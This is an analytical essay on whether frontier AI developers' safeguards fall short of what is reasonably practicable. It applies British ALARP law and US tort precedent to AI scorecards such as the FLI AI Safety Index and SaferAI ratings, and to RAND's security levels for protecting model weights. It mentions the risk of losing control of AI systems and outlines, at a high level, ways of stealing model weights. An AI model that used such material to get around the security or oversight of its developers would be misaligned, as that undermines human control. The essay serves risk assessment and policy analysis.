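# Do frontier AI developers' safeguards, taken together, fall short of what is practicable?

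## What a finding against the whole industry has to show

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and there are few others. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice is written for such companies, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 of them.

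The Code singles out four kinds of harm. A model might help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might let people carry out large cyberattacks they could not have managed alone. Someone might use it to manipulate populations, or a few people in powerful positions. And people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model itself. Many of the people harmed would not be the developer's customers and would never have agreed to the risk.

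A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent serious harm from a model. Some safeguards shape the model itself: developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Security measures protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Developers can also limit release, by opening a new model to vetted users first or by not offering the weights for download. Organisational safeguards include tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, and a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. These measures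 depend on each other. For example, classifiers only help if the weights are secure, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

### Three different complaints

People who call these safeguards inadequate may mean that the remaining risk is unacceptable, that developers do less than they promised, or that developers do less than they reasonably could. Critics often don't distinguish between these claims, although evidence for one may not support another.

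Showing that a risk is unacceptable requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, which some industries have drawn. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra precautions. These serve as a proxy for risk but don't measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Anyone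 who argues that the risk is unacceptable therefore has to argue first for where the line should be.

A complaint about broken promises is simpler, since it requires showing only what a company promised and what it did. It also has some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. But such a complaint is of little use against a company that promised little.

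Whether a developer does less than it reasonably could depends on whether a better precaution was available and whether the developer had a good enough reason not to take it. This test requires neither a fixed limit on acceptable risk nor a promise from the developer. A developer can pass it and still leave an unacceptable risk, in which case the only remedy left is to stop the activity. A developer that keeps every promise can still fail if the promises were weak, and one that breaks a promise can still pass. On this last point, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that an employer who has set itself a higher standard than the law requires may relax to the accepted one.

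### What "reasonably practicable" means

British safety law has a developed test for this kind of complaint, usually traced to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner's widow sued the public body that ran Britain's coal mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage used by miners). As CASCAIDr (2017), a legal charity, summarises the case, an owner could escape liability for a breach only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent it.

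Lawyers still quote Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The phrase is narrower than "physically possible", and it requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice that the precaution would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the precaution out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is insignificant beside it; a sacrifice somewhat larger than the risk is not enough.

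An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend a measure only if its benefit *B*, the value of the harm it prevents, exceeds its cost *C*. Under the British rule, the duty-holder must adopt the measure unless *C* is greater than *d* × *B*, where *d* is some number above 1. HSE offers no formula for *d*, but its guide says that the greater the initial risk, the greater the disproportion the duty-holder must accept. In the guide's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, adds that *C* is the cost net of any money the measure saves the company, for instance on replacing equipment.

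Edwards has limits as an authority. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, points out that it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the basis of HSE's enforcement today. But the Act kept the phrase "reasonably practicable", and HSE treats Asquith's words as the definition.

Inspectors seldom work out what is reasonably practicable from scratch. They start from good practice, which HSE uses to mean the standards for controlling a risk that it has recognised as satisfying the law. These may come from official codes, technical standards or an industry's own well-defined practices. In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE tells inspectors to expect relevant good practice "as a minimum". It distinguishes this from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum.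 Where one event could harm large numbers of people, good practice may not be enough, and the duty-holder must consider what else would reduce the risk and take any of those further measures that are reasonably practicable. In such cases HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable.

A new technology may have no recognised good practice. HSE then tells duty-holders to follow whatever existing practice fits, look for further measures, and compare the sacrifice each measure requires with the risk it removes. HSE presumes that duty-holders will adopt these further measures. Frontier AI is in roughly this position. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in safety assurance, observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in other fields can derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI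 does not yet have.

But if good practice is whatever the industry normally does, an industry in which everyone is careless would always pass. An American court addressed this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings, which led four other tows to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest left the matter to their crews. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. The case did not require him to go that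 far, since some tugs did carry radios.

### A borrowed test

Neither case concerns software, and nobody is obliged to judge AI companies by rules made for coal mines and tugboats. Feakins and colleagues give one reason for doing so. Safety engineers multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. If the harm is human extinction and its severity is treated as infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and no model could ever pass. To avoid this, Feakins and colleagues propose the British principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means judging whether the next precaution is worth its cost. This only partly solves the problem, because an infinite harm would also justify any expense on any precaution, however little it helped. The test therefore works only for finite harms, however large. It is also difficult to apply when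 nobody knows the probabilities well.

The laws that come closest to applying this test to AI are about workplaces. HSE holds that existing British law already covers AI at work. Where a use of AI affects health and safety, the employer must assess the risk, including from cyber threats, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. In Australia, New South Wales has gone further by naming AI in statute. Its *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of algorithms, AI, automation or online platforms does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Most of the Act had not come into force by April 2026. Both regimes mainly concern firms that use AI systems and the people who work for them. They do not describe the situation of a developer whose model helps a stranger make a pathogen.

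The European Union did not adopt ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in its AI Act. While the Act was still in draft, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording, which would have had providers reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". The final text of Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the category for sensitive uses such as recruitment, to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, and to bring what remains down to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Article covers only risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, but it does not include ALARP's gross disproportion test.

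Article 55 covers frontier models themselves and obliges their providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but it doesn't specify how far mitigation must go. The Code of Practice partly fills that gap. Signatories write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them. They accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers themselves accept as the best available. On paper, this is a more demanding starting point than HSE's good practice. But the Code also calls for measures to be proportionate to the risk, and doesn't specify how much cost would justify leaving one out.

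So reasonable practicability is a borrowed standard when applied to frontier developers. A company that fails it has done less than British law would require of a chemical plant with comparable hazards. This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't by itself mean the company has broken an AI law.

### Four things to prove

To show that a developer's safeguards are weaker than practicable, an assessor has to establish how much protection they give now, that a better measure exists, that the developer could have adopted it in time, and that its cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would have removed.

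A finding against the whole industry has to rest on measurements of how much protection the safeguards currently provide. A developer's framework describes what it intends to do, and its practice may be better or worse. Comparing developers only with one another is also not enough. Many developers now assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, and the baseline is sometimes a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a rise in total risk. If each company releases a model only slightly more dangerous than its rival's last one, every release looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

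A finding against the whole industry has to identify better measures that exist in practice. HSE warns its staff against insisting on every precaution that anyone could think of. The most convincing proof that a measure exists is that a comparable company already uses it, but here Hand and HSE appear to disagree. Hand wrote that the tug owners who had thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". HSE's guide lists it as a fallacy that a high standard becomes reasonably practicable because a few employers have adopted it, since they may have done so to meet corporate responsibility goals or to honour an agreement with staff. They disagree less than it seems, because Hand had already found that an adequate receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave great protection. The one line that supplied radios showed that a tug could carry one, and the low price made it reasonable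 to expect the same of other owners. Likewise, a safeguard's use at one AI developer is good evidence that it is feasible, but much weaker evidence that its cost is proportionate elsewhere.

Whether a safeguard was practicable depends on when it became known, and the field moves quickly. A defence published in June cannot be held against the release of a model in March, though it may count against leaving that model unchanged in December. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects new plant to meet current good practice from the start, but it accepts that fully upgrading existing plant may not be reasonably practicable and looks for partial solutions. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and each release is more like new plant than old in this respect. The difficulty of retrofitting a safeguard therefore excuses its absence only briefly, except in open-weight models,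 whose developers cannot add or repair anything in copies already downloaded.

On cost, Asquith's "money, time or trouble" takes in a good deal more than engineers' salaries. A classifier that wrongly blocks a biology student is a cost, and so is a launch delayed by a month of testing. Competition complicates the sum. To one developer acting alone, a month's delay may mean losing customers to a rival. If every developer takes the same month, nobody loses ground, and what remains is that the public gets the model's benefits a month later. A finding against the whole industry can fairly use the second, smaller figure, but a finding against a single company has to deal with the first. (Whether lost market share belongs on Asquith's scale at all is open to argument.)

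Only the risk that a measure would remove counts in its favour. For example, the Code exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already free to download. Guarding the weaker model's weights would then protect the public from very little.

In Edwards, the burden of showing gross disproportion lay on the mine owner, who had the figures. An outside critic of AI developers has no court to make them produce theirs. A fair arrangement is for the critic to establish the level of protection, the better measure and the date, and to give a reasoned estimate of the cost. A developer that disputes the estimate can then correct it from its own figures. If the developer stays silent, the estimate is the best evidence available, but it is not proven, since the developer may have done the calculation and kept it private.

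### Three firms and three measures

All this applies to one developer at a time, and a claim about the whole industry has to hold for the best developer too. Suppose there are three firms and three worthwhile measures: classifiers that screen requests and answers, testing by outsiders before release, and a rule that no one can copy the model weights without a second person's approval. Suppose each measure removes a risk that the other two don't, and none is grossly expensive for any of the firms. Six of the nine possible safeguards are in place, in one of two patterns.

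| | Pattern one | Pattern two |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | classifiers, outside testing | classifiers, outside testing, second approval |
| Firm B | outside testing, second approval | classifiers, outside testing |
| Firm C | classifiers, second approval | classifiers |

In pattern one, each of the three firms falls short because it lacks a measure that both its rivals already use. The assessor can point to those rivals as working examples and ask why the firm has not followed. No single firm lags behind the others, but the industry as a whole protects the public less well than it could with methods it already has.

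Pattern two also averages two measures per firm but supports a different conclusion. Firms B and C fall short of Firm A, which does not fall short of any other firm. To include Firm A in the finding, the assessor needs a fourth measure that no firm has adopted, such as keeping the weights encrypted even while the model is running. Hand wrote about this kind of universal neglect, but the case before him did not involve it. The finding is possible but harder to prove, because the assessor cannot use a competitor's experience to show that the measure works at this scale or what it costs. The evidence has to come from trials, from other industries with similar secrets, or from engineers willing to estimate the measure's cost.

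Real firms are more complicated than these patterns, because a firm that lacks a measure may have a substitute for it. Firm A in pattern one might do without a second approval because it keeps its weights on machines that no single employee can reach. HSE would accept such a substitute if the risk were no greater than under the usual method. An assessor of AI developers should do the same, which means checking for substitutes after counting the missing measures.

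For written commitments, at least, the industry looks like pattern one. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They then combined the best mark any company had earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. Even Anthropic was therefore 20 points below what the companies together had already put in writing. The gap between the median and this composite was widest in risk governance, which covers matters such as who decides, who audits and who can object. The median there was 20%, and the composite scored 75%.

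That result rules out the defence that nobody could ask for stronger commitments because no company makes them. It does not show what companies do in practice, because the marks record only whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Nor has anyone estimated what it would cost a single company to carry out the whole composite framework at once.

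## How to read the external grades

Framework scores cover only what companies have written down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to grade what they do, and is probably the most widely reported scorecard of AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It has published four editions since 2024, and no company has scored above a C+ in any of them.

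Whether the external grades are a judgment on the whole industry depends on what the reviewers compared the companies with. If they compared them with each other, the grades only rank the companies, and the top one may have few shortcomings.

### Who graded what

The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company policies, benchmark results, press reports and model cards (the technical reports that companies publish with a model). They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts, who were volunteers according to the institute, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew. Most are professors, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

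The institute set no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much, for example, a missing bug bounty mattered compared with thorough testing. Staff averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. All six domains therefore count equally, though information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four.

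Risk assessment covers the tests a company actually ran on its flagship model. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use. Existential safety covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including research on how to control them. Governance covers legal structure and whistleblowing policies.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
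|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
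| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

On this scale a B is worth 3.0 and a C 2.0, and a plus or minus moves the grade by 0.3. The institute evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7).

### A flat line at the top

Anthropic led the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in 2024, with a C and 2.13 points, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. That edition had 42 indicators, so its scores are only roughly comparable with later ones. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition, 2.67 in the winter 2025 edition and 2.66 in 2026. The top score has moved by no more than 0.03 in a year.

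The average hides changes in individual grades. Over those three editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to C+ to B-, while its grade for governance fell from A- to B- and then rose to B. The last rise in the framework grade is odd, because Anthropic had just withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers also credited the framework with more detailed definitions and threat models than its rivals have, which apparently counted for more.

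Scores below the top have mostly fallen. Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions, and their mean score dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. Only Meta improved. The biggest drops were in risk assessment, where six of the eight got a lower letter grade. This is more worrying than a drop in information sharing would be, because risk assessment is the domain closest to what companies do before they release a model.

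Anthropic's steady score is hard to interpret. If the reviewers applied the same standard each time, Anthropic's practices did not improve while its models became much more capable. If they expected more as the models improved, a steady score means that Anthropic's practices improved in step with its models. The institute asks for absolute standards and keeps its indicators largely stable, which favours the first reading, but seven reviewers grading by judgement may well have raised their expectations without meaning to.

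### Anthropic against the best of its rivals

One way to test whether better measures exist is to take the highest grade any company received in each domain. In 2026, these were a C+ for risk assessment, a B- for both current harms and frameworks, a D+ for existential safety, a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing. Anthropic received all of these grades, which average 2.55 when converted to points.

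The imaginary company's unrounded score is slightly higher than Anthropic's, because the institute ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ there, so OpenAI leads by less than 0.4 of a point. Risk assessment makes up a sixth of the total, so the imaginary company would score at most about 2.73, against Anthropic's 2.66. The 2025 editions give much the same result. In the summer edition, OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single grade step on current harms, and in the winter edition no company had a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain.

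Comparison with peers therefore counts against the other eight companies. OpenAI falls about 0.4 short of the composite, Google DeepMind about 0.7 and Mistral about 2.4. Each of the eight has at least one competitor that already does better in some domain, like Firms B and C in the second pattern above. Anthropic is in Firm A's position, so the comparison counts very little against it.

That is a weak defence for Anthropic, because six broad grades are averages that can hide measures a company lacks. Stelling and colleagues published framework scores for both four broad dimensions and all 65 criteria. A composite of the best mark in each dimension would score 37.5%, against Anthropic's 34%. A composite of the best mark on each criterion would score 51% overall and 54% on risk treatment alone. Both composites draw on the same underlying marks, so the overall gap to Anthropic grows from about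 3 points to 17 only because the second comparison is finer.

Some of the criteria behind that gap are concrete. Anthropic scored 0% on having a management committee for risk, while G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a standing body that reviews test results and advises the leadership, while Anthropic scored 10% on that criterion. For board oversight of risk, OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90%, compared with 25% for Anthropic.

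Several facts weaken the finer comparison a little. It uses the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, and some of those marks may reflect generous grading rather than good practice, so some gap would appear even between equally good companies. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI, the non-profit where they did the work, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, and the company replaced it in February 2026. Still, a 17-point gap is large, and OpenAI's advisory group is a working example at a company of the same kind.

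### What an absolute standard adds

The reviewers' grading sheets used absolute performance scales, so even the top company could get a poor grade. Anthropic's C+ therefore means that, on average, these experts thought the best company fell well short of what they wanted, which a ranking could not have shown.

What they wanted is less clear, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Russell has stated his own standard in public. In Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its winter edition, he asks companies to prove that they can hold the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compares with the requirements for nuclear reactors. This is a limit on acceptable risk, so a low grade on this basis wouldn't show that a company had left any practicable precaution undone.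 (If all seven reviewers had applied Russell's test strictly, it is hard to see how anyone could have earned even a D+ for existential safety.)

The reviewers' comments are more useful here than their letter grades because they name precautions that were missing across almost the whole group. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. These trials measure how much more people can do with the model's help than without it, for example in a biology laboratory. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Companies had also said very little about the risks of using new models internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

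These omissions may be examples of the universal neglect that Judge Hand described, but they differ in how easily a critic could show that the missing precaution was practicable. Uplift trials are clearly possible. The institute's own grading sheet lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial among Google DeepMind's evidence, apparently from work on the previous Gemini model. It is unclear whether a company could run one in time for every release. Testing before internal use needs no new method, only a change in the order of steps, and its main drawback is delay. Independent review is somewhere in between. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use outside testers, but the institute objects that both companies offer to pay them, which makes them less independent.

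In the list of recommendations on its website, the Future of Life Institute says that each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort", but it doesn't estimate the effort or expense. For Anthropic it recommends restoring the withdrawn pause pledge, setting numerical risk thresholds, giving prevention as much attention as detection, and strengthening safeguards on military use. Publishing a pause pledge is easy, but a company that honoured it could lose most of its lead over its rivals. Numerical thresholds may also be difficult. Even Stelling and colleagues' criterion-by-criterion composite reached only 28% in the dimension that covers them, and the researchers suggest that companies may lack the methods to do much better yet. Improving risk governance looks easier, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

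A low absolute score can also result from a demanding standard. In an early exercise, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices in a British government paper and found that none met more than 82% of them. Stelling and colleagues, who call their benchmark "aspirational", gave the highest-scoring company 34%. Companies changed between the two exercises, but the two scores also measure different things. An assessor who wants to know what is practicable learns more from the items a company missed than from either percentage.

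### Objections to the Index

The most serious objection to the Index is that it depends on what companies disclose. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In 2026, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey, and they took the four lowest places. Perhaps companies that do little about safety have little to report, or perhaps not answering lowered their scores. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering. But the reviewers also criticised it for weak testing and for reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors, so not answering can't be the only reason for its fall.

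Chinese companies publish few voluntary commitments, which the institute acknowledges may partly reflect China's greater reliance on government rules and draft standards. To reduce the resulting bias, it gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. But grades in the safety frameworks domain are still based on published frameworks, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published any.

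Two of the 37 indicators look self-serving. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its projects. Refusing to sign it is a position on policy, and an assessor can't use it to judge how well a company protects its models.

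The two indicators distort the scores only slightly, though. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, the pair could move a company's overall score by at most 0.14. Leaving out the entire domain lowers Anthropic's average, calculated from the published letter grades, from 2.55 to 2.40 and does not change the order of the top four companies. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, as Cumming reports, but the company still got a D for information sharing. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, defended the survey by telling Axios that it was already influencing discussions inside companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

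The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in the United States in February 2026, and it says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure". Axios points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, though it concedes that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It could answer the criticism better by publishing each reviewer's grades without names. Readers could then see whether one or two harsh reviewers lowered the average, and whether a difference as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningful.

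Mistral made a different complaint to Axios, arguing that the Index penalises its release of open-weight models even though customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable point about some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from removing safeguards by further training, but it doesn't explain Mistral's F for risk assessment. The institute's grading sheet records no published tests of Mistral's flagship for biological, chemical or cyber risks. A company can run such tests whether or not it releases the weights, and it has more reason to run them if it can't recall the model afterwards.

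Finally, the institute's text and its table do not always match. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, whereas the table gives it a C, which fits a score of 2.28. The text also states that no company exceeds C- for existential safety, which is true but misleading because the highest grade in the table is a D+. These slips don't affect the ranking, but they suggest that readers shouldn't rely much on a one-step difference between grades.

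### How far other scorecards agree

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* reported its ratings in July 2025, and SaferAI updated them in July 2026. The ratings use 65 criteria, as does the study by Stelling and colleagues, who carried it out at SaferAI. An assessor should therefore treat the ratings and the study as one line of evidence.

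The Index isn't fully independent of that work either. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the grading. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had chosen their questions and collected their evidence separately. Their grades also differed in severity. Using closely related evidence, the Index reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. Anthropic revised the framework between the two assessments, but the Index reviewers can hardly have thought the revision a great improvement, given what they wrote about the pause pledge. They probably gave the higher grade because they used a more lenient standard.

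When the rankings differ, it is usually because they use different evidence. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the Index places Google DeepMind well ahead overall. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks and marked down phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Google DeepMind uses often. The Index also counts research, model cards and outside testing, where Google DeepMind is stronger. The broader evidence seems preferable for a question about protection, although vague commitments are still a fault because outsiders cannot hold anyone to them.

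The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford, asks a narrower question and doesn't borrow from SaferAI. In its latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40. IBM came top, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall does not show that companies became that much more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team had raised the bar on several indicators and added companies it had never scored before. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.)

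The Stanford results confirm xAI's poor showing elsewhere, but they also show how much transparency and safety can differ. IBM's first place is for openness, and Wan and colleagues did not test whether its safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for industry-leading transparency, but a list from Stanford CRFM shows that Anthropic was among the six companies that did not submit their own reports to the Stanford team, which had to compile one for it. Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted theirs.

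Other assessments don't change the picture much. Researchers at UC Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with recommended risk-management practices in April 2026 and found uneven adherence, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews what 13 providers publish about the effects of their models after release and also finds uneven progress. It notes that providers increasingly share information privately, which voluntary commitments and new laws encourage. This trend could distort every scorecard built on public documents, because a company that briefs a regulator in detail and publishes less could lose marks even if it is as safe as before, or safer.

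A newer scorecard tests the models directly, so a company cannot improve its result by writing a better policy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether their refusals hold up under common methods of attack. The tests do not cover who inside the company can overrule a safety team, or whether anyone examined the model before staff began using it.

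None of these grades measures how well a company guards its model weights. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "cannot assess" spending on that protection because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they test their models for dangerous cyber abilities. A company can do that testing well and still leave its own weights poorly protected. Stelling and colleagues scored what frameworks promise about security. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned any outside check that their measures reach the required level, and each received 25% for it.

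## Comparing the protection of model weights with published security levels

Developers and their critics mostly discuss weight security using the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND estimated that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

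### What each level should stop

RAND's team listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking into a data centre. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The team sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It then asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company.

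These scores helped to set the security level at which each defence first appears, which is the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weakest classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the two strongest, so defences against those eight first appear at SL4 or SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
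|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, encrypted transfer, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage with few authorised users, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
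| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, hardware from only the most trusted suppliers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights makes the protections around the first copy pointless. RAND also did not design SL2 to stop insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

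RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A finding that a company falls short of SL2 or SL3 therefore has firmer expert support than a finding that it falls short of SL4. RAND also calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a company could reach a level by other means.

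### What developers say about themselves

No independent audit placing a named developer on this scale appears to be public. Developers have published claims about their own security and recommendations about how much security future models will need, but these are weaker evidence than an audit.

Anthropic has made the most specific claim. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under the company's ASL-3 standard, which covers security and misuse. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force listed the attackers that the security measures should stop, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", a category that includes people who can request access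 to systems that process the weights.

This amounts to a claim of roughly SL3 security on RAND's scale, except that it excludes some insiders. The exclusion matters because, as RAND points out, an outside attacker can pose as an insider or take over an employee's device.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend security levels that the whole field should reach for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates these recommendations from what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives only recommended levels and describes each as the minimum that the field should apply. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

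| What the model can do | Google DeepMind: level for the field | Anthropic: level for the industry | Anthropic: own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest skills or resources to make chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
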